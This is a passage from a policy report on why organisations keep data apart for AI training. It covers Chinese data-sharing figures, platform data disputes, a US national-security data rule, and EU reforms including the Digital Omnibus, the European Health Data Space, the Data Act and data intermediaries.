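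Figures on listings have a similar weakness. Zhang (2026) reports in *国家数据局：鼓励基于词元应用的商业模式创新* that by July 2026 about 40,000 organisations had joined the national data infrastructure and offered some 60,000 products. Officials also counted more than 120,000 high-quality datasets for AI in the country. At the end of June, the national dataset service had only 1,433 datasets, about 1.2% of that number. The service had opened in April, and owners may share datasets elsewhere, but organisations that build datasets do not necessarily offer them to others.

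Actual use is a better measure. Wuhan's city platform listed 1,496 products and had handled more than 150,000 requests for data, according to Securities Times. That averages roughly 100 requests per product, but nothing indicates how many came from competitors.

Government offices do exchange data on a large scale. By the end of 2024, they had used their sharing hub more than 540 billion times, according to Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO (2026). Data open to the public grew by only 7.1% that year, while the total data stored in China grew by 20.8%. Ministries may therefore be opening their silos to one another faster than to outsiders, although the figures do not show how much of the exchange the twenty measures caused.

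Large platforms' known refusals to share data seem to stem from rivalry. In June 2017 Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, and the delivery company SF Express stopped exchanging parcel data. Each blamed the other and cited the security of customers' information. SF also accused Cainiao of pressing it to leave Tencent's cloud service for Alibaba's. The exchange resumed within days, after the postal regulator intervened.

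In 2019 Alibaba's finance affiliate, now called Ant Group, and Tencent reportedly refused to give their borrowers' records to Baihang, a credit bureau backed by the central bank. Both companies were shareholders in the bureau, but the records helped them decide whom to lend to. Two years later, while regulators were making Ant restructure, its consumer-credit service announced it was joining the central bank's own credit register. State pressure seems to have opened that silo, rather than a new technique or a looser privacy law.

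Hou and Shi write that leading internet companies still hoard data inside closed networks of their own services and prefer to sell finished products. They do not name the companies or measure how common this is.

### An American barrier built for national security

Some laws keep data apart for reasons unrelated to privacy. A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds include genomic data on more than 100 people and health or financial data on more than 10,000. Above these limits, the rule bans data sales and allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts only under strict security conditions. It applies even if the people concerned consent. It also covers anonymous or encrypted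 data, because the government fears that a hostile state could identify people or use the data to study whole groups. An American hospital could therefore comply with every privacy law and still be barred from selling a Chinese partner access to 20,000 anonymised patient records, unless an exemption applied.

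## Can new European law open the silos?

New European law can open some silos, mostly by requiring organisations to share data. The Data Act already gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce. From 2029, the European Health Data Space will require hospitals and health companies to open their records to approved projects. The Digital Omnibus, a separate plan to loosen the GDPR, is still under negotiation. Its clauses on AI would mainly help organisations reuse data they already hold, and none would force competitors to share theirs.

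### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The package would amend the GDPR, the Data Act and the rules on cookies and security incidents to cut compliance costs. Its backers expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

Three of the proposed changes to the GDPR matter most for training AI:

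- Information would be personal data for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify someone.
- A new Article 88c would confirm that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object.
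- A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set even though the developer tried to keep it out.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, so there is no official estimate of how much more data organisations would share. Many governments complained about this, according to a June 2026 note from the Council of the EU to their ambassadors.

### What the governments changed

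The package becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, agree on one text. The governments first removed most of the Commission's proposals on AI and later put some back.

In February 2026 they deleted the new definition of personal data from their draft, and in April they dropped Article 88c too. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the April draft, gives three main reasons for dropping the article. Data-protection authorities had already accepted that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest. A rule about one technology did not suit a law meant to apply to all technologies. And developers might find an unconditional right to object hard to implement.

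By June a sentence on AI and legitimate interest had returned, but only in the preamble. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech trade association AAVIT. In September a new draft restored the AI provision, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026). On 7 October the ambassadors failed to agree, but on 21 October they settled on a negotiating mandate.

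Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes what the mandate would change:

- The definition of personal data stays as it is, but a new Article 25a says that coded data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. Processors always remain covered.
- Article 88bis, the successor to Article 88c, allows organisations to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest.
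- Sensitive data may be in a training set only incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The onward-transfer rule in Article 25a is stricter than the Commission's definition. Suppose a research institute receives coded scans that it cannot link to anyone, and passes them to an insurer that could match the treatment dates with its own claims. The institute could argue under the Commission's wording that the scans were never personal data in its hands, but under the governments' wording it would be processing personal data when it sent them to the insurer.

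However, the right to object became weaker. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, but Article 88bis refers to the existing right in Article 21, under which a company can often refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, whereas noyb writes that the AI clause passed with Germany's support. Rudl's account is more specific, but both may be correct. Germany objected to weak protection for trade secrets, the missing impact assessment and the cookie rules, so it may have voted against the package without opposing the AI clause. It had also proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

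The EU's heads of government had wanted a deal before the end of 2026, but Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and talks on a final text can start only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the two members of Parliament in charge of the file disagree sharply. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

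### Sharing with others or reusing one's own data

An organisation that wants to combine data with a partner faces different obstacles from one that wants to reuse its own records. The table compares each clause of the October mandate with both sets of obstacles.

| Clause | Two organisations combining data | One organisation reusing its own |
|---|---|---|
| Coded data not personal for some recipients (Article 25a) | Helps the recipient, but the sender still needs a lawful basis | Little effect, because it can usually identify the people |
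| Legitimate interest for AI (Article 88bis) | Some help with the lawful basis | Most help |
| Exception for leftover sensitive data | Little help, since data that the developer cannot delete must not reach third parties | Helps |

Article 25a would be useful to the hospitals in Munich and Stockholm. If Munich sent coded scans and Stockholm could not identify the patients, Stockholm could use the scans without applying the GDPR. But this already follows from the Court of Justice's SRB ruling, so the article would mainly add legal certainty. Munich would still need a lawful basis and an exception under Article 9 before sending the scans.

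The two AI clauses would hardly help the hospitals. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, and a collection of tumour scans contains health data on purpose, not incidentally. The research provisions would help them more. According to the Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that month's draft included a common definition of scientific research, confirmed that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, and removed the duty to inform people about such reuse. A common definition would not replace Germany's and Sweden's separate conditions for health data, but lawyers in both countries could at least start from the same definition of research.

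The bank and the retailer would gain less. The retailer can recognise its own customers in the bank's records, so the GDPR would still apply to those records despite Article 25a. The bank could cite Article 88bis when it disclosed salaries to train the sales model, but the project would still have to pass the purpose-limitation test. A bank that trained a fraud model on its own customers' payments would find both tests easier to pass.

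### The case for looser rules

Businesses mostly argue that the present rules are hard to apply. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by associations of technology and medical-device companies among others, complains of "overlapping, fragmented, and often contradictory rules" that add cost and hamper innovation. On this view, a clearer law could lead to more sharing even if it permitted nothing new.

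In the earlier example, a cautious bank refused a project worth €1 million because its lawyers, who were 95% sure it was lawful, put the expected loss at €2.5 million. If a new clause made them 99% sure, the expected loss would fall to €0.5 million and the bank would go ahead. The break-even point is 98%. With a few more percentage points of certainty, organisations could therefore go ahead with projects that the law already allows, and customers would lose no legal protection.

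This argument works best for Article 25a, because many hospitals and companies exchange coded data and their lawyers currently have to apply a court ruling about an unusual set of comments. It is weaker for Article 88bis, whose meaning is already disputed. noyb reads the clause as an automatic presumption that an AI company's interest prevails. Cornelißen thinks companies must still weigh their interest against people's rights, because the clause refers to the provision that contains this test. That reference fits Cornelißen's reading better, but companies would certainly cite the clause when weighing those interests, and a court might take years to decide how much it counts.

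Some supporters of reform think the governments have left too much to the regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written before the AI clause returned to the draft, objects that the reforms had largely moved into the preamble and future EDPB guidance. This would let the same authorities that businesses complain are too cautious decide what the reform meant. The October mandate still gives the EDPB the job of explaining how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice.

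Industry groups were willing to wait for a more ambitious text. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a joint appeal published by the marketing-industry federation FEDMA, urged governments not to put speed before competitiveness. But until the negotiations end, a hospital's lawyers have to plan for both the old rules and several possible new ones.

### The case against

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the proposal's new definition of personal data in a joint opinion in February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

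Their objection is about scope. Data outside the definition loses all the GDPR's protection at once, including people's rights to see it and have it erased, whereas a limit on one rule leaves the others in place. The June note from the Council of the EU adds a practical difficulty. If the status of data depends on what each company can do with it, authorities must investigate each company's abilities before they know whether the law applies. A company could also arrange its departments or contracts so that the part using the data appeared unable to identify anyone.

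The two authorities were less opposed to the AI clause, Article 88c. According to Agence Europe (2026), they supported it on condition that it came with safeguards, so the governments went further than the regulators when they deleted it in April. noyb now complains that Article 88bis requires no real safeguards, because the duties it mentions already apply to all processing.

noyb's main argument concerns who would benefit. Google, Meta and Microsoft have collected personal data for decades, while most European companies have neither as much data nor as much money to spend on AI. A rule that makes it easier for everyone to train on existing data gives the most to whoever has the most data. It does not help a small retailer that has never seen the bank's records. Gal and Aviv criticised the GDPR in similar terms, as a law that favours data use within one large firm, and Article 88bis could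 widen that advantage. The Digital Markets Act would still require the largest platforms to get consent before combining data from different services, but it would not stop them from training on each service's data separately.

Robin Berjon, a technology strategist, argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that unclear rules can favour large companies too. Companies invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. Where they are not, large companies can treat legal uncertainty as a business cost, but small ones often cannot. Berjon accepts that European rules have grown too complex, but finds that only a few of the proposed changes would simplify them. Berjon's argument supports the aim of legal certainty but casts doubt on whether the Omnibus would achieve it.

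People may also find it harder to discover what companies do with their data, because the governments want to make it easier for companies to reject excessive access requests. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Such requests become a more important check on organisations if they are to share more data with less need for consent.

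### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space takes a different approach, because it creates a duty to share and a controlled place to do it. This EU regulation came into force in March 2025. One part helps patients and doctors to use medical records across borders. Another covers secondary use, which includes research, policy-making and the training and testing of AI, and works as follows:

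1. A researcher, company or public body applies to a health data access body, a public office that every member state must have. The applicant explains which data it needs and why.
2. The office checks the purpose and decides whether to grant a permit, normally within three months.
3. The organisations that hold the data must supply it to the office, normally within another three months. They include hospitals, disease registries and drug companies, but very small firms are generally exempt.
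4. The applicant analyses the data in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which it cannot copy the records. The data is anonymous, or coded if the project would not work with anonymous data.
5. Only anonymous results may leave the system, and the applicant must publish its findings.

These rules will apply to most kinds of health data from 26 March 2029, and to genomic data and some other kinds from March 2031. They do not require patients' consent, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Countries may make exceptions to the opt-out for certain important public purposes.

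This would remove much of the legal obstacle for the tumour project. The Munich hospital would have a legal duty to supply its scans, and such a duty is one of the GDPR's six lawful bases. The new regulation also provides the exception for health data. The team training the model would still need its own lawful basis, such as a public task or legitimate interest. Munich and Stockholm would depend less on two national research laws because the duty comes from EU law, although countries may set stricter conditions for genetic data and some other categories.

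The duty also addresses commercial reasons for withholding data. A large hospital cannot refuse to share data on the grounds that its own model is already good or that a competitor would benefit. A drug company can say that its data contains trade secrets, but the access body decides how to protect them and may refuse the applicant only if no measure would protect them adequately. Holders can recover the cost of preparing the data but cannot charge what it is worth to the applicant. Authorities can fine holders that obstruct access.

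Defenders of separation can object that failing to opt out is not the same as agreeing, and that many patients will never hear about the opt-out. The system also creates new places where large amounts of health data are combined, even if only for one project at a time. But the regulation forbids some of the uses people are likely to fear most, including advertising and decisions about a person's insurance, loan or job. These bans respond to the main concern of Germany's 1983 census ruling, although they depend on the access bodies to enforce them.

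Opt-outs also change who is represented in the data. If 10% of patients opt out at random, a study of 600 people with a rare tumour loses about 60 of them, which matters little. But if half of one minority opts out because its members distrust the authorities, a model trained on the data may work badly for that group, and developers may not be able to see why.

A permit does not solve the practical problems either. Finland has had a similar national system since 2020, and researchers there have complained about delays and costs. Under the EU rules, an applicant could wait six months for its data even if everyone met the normal deadlines. Hospitals will still record the same test in different ways. A common European format for exchanging scans between doctors becomes compulsory only in 2031, two years after most of the rules on research access. A trained model may leave the secure environment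 only if it is anonymous, which could be difficult to prove for a model of a rare disease.

Like a trusted execution environment, the secure environment lets users compute on records they cannot take away. It relies mainly on an operator and legal penalties instead of a sealed chip, so patients have to trust a public office rather than the chip's manufacturer.

### The Data Act

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products such as cars, tractors and factory machines, whose manufacturers often kept the data to themselves. Users can demand the readily available data their product generates and have the manufacturer send it to another company. The user pays nothing, but the manufacturer may charge the other company a reasonable fee. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new connected products so that users can access the data.

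Under the Data Act, the operator of a wind farm can therefore have the gearbox readings sent to an independent repair firm. The firm can use them to train a model that predicts breakdowns if the operator agrees to that purpose. But the Act does not create a common pool of data, so the firm must persuade each operator separately. To train on readings from 50 wind farms, it may need requests from 50 customers, whereas the manufacturer may already receive data from all of them.

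The law also leaves the silos between direct competitors largely closed. A company that receives the data may not use it to develop a competing product, so another turbine maker cannot use the law to improve its own turbines. The largest platforms cannot receive data under this right. The law covers the data the machine recorded but not the conclusions the manufacturer drew from it, so it does not give anyone access to the manufacturer's trained model.

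Trade secrets are the most disputed exception. The manufacturer must normally hand over data that contains them if the recipient accepts measures to keep them confidential. Under Article 4(8), it may refuse in exceptional circumstances if it can show it is highly likely to suffer serious economic damage despite those measures. It must judge each request separately and notify the national authority of any refusal.

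During the Omnibus talks, some governments wanted to widen this exception and drop the automatic notice to the authority, according to the Council of the EU's June note to ambassadors. They argued that trade secrets are strategically important to industry and that proving likely damage is too burdensome. A supplier with a valuable production method has good reason to worry, since a competitor cannot forget what it has learned, even if it has signed a confidentiality agreement. But without the notices, authorities would find it harder to see how often manufacturers refuse, or whether they use trade secrets as an excuse, as some companies may use privacy.

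The final mandate strengthens trade secret protection, one of Germany's main demands, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The same package would thus make it easier to train AI on personal data and easier for manufacturers to withhold machine data. If commercial rivalry is a major cause of silos, stronger trade secret protection could restore some of those that the Data Act has only just opened.

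The GDPR still applies to personal data requested under the Data Act. A haulage company that asks for its lorries' location logs, which are also data about the drivers, needs a lawful basis to receive them. A manufacturer could cite privacy to delay such a request, although it may have a duty to check that the company has a lawful basis.

### Data intermediaries

The EU tried to make voluntary sharing easier with the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. It regulates data intermediaries, companies that connect those who hold data with those who want to use it. An intermediary must register with an authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and stay neutral, which includes not using the data for its own purposes. The Act also lets people and companies donate data for the public good through recognised organisations.

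Few companies have registered as data intermediaries. Two years after the rules began to apply, the EU's public register listed a few dozen at most. The neutrality rules are meant to earn data holders' trust, but they prohibit some of the most obvious ways to make money, such as selling analyses of the data. A company that complies takes on duties and costs with no assurance of finding customers.

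The Commission now wants to repeal the Data Governance Act as a separate law and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary would no longer need a separate legal entity. These changes would make it cheaper to enter the market. They might also reduce trust, because a bank may hesitate to give its records to a company where another department sells financial products.

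Neither version gives anyone a new reason to share. An intermediary can help the bank and the retailer write a contract, check each other's data and keep records of its use. It cannot supply a lawful basis for the sales model, and the companies would still have to notify customers. If the large bank won't share because it fears losing customers to the small one, a neutral intermediary will not help unless it can also arrange a payment. China's data exchanges had a similar problem. They provided a marketplace, but many had little trade.

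### What a duty to share could cost

If voluntary schemes fail because data holders lose by sharing, legislators could impose the duty to share data on other industries too. In the earlier fraud example, such a duty would secure the two banks' joint gain of €10 million, but the large bank would be worse off.

That calculation takes the data as given. Suppose the large bank spends €4 million a year on investigating suspicious payments and labelling them correctly, and earns €5 million from customers who value the extra protection. If it has to give the labels to every competitor, those customers no longer have a reason to prefer it. The bank would lose the €5 million and could save €4 million by stopping the work, which would leave both banks training on worse data the next year.

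Legislators can reduce this problem by setting a price for the labels. The large bank would continue if the small one paid it at least €4 million a year, as long as no other bank could copy the labels for free. But the authority that set the price would lack reliable figures, just as the two banks do.

The danger is smaller for hospitals, because they must examine patients and keep records anyway. A duty to share scans is unlikely to stop doctors from taking them, but it might discourage a hospital from paying specialists to outline each tumour by hand, since others could use the outlines for little more than the cost of preparing the file. Connected machines fall in between, because a turbine needs sensors to run safely, but its manufacturer can choose whether to add more for research.
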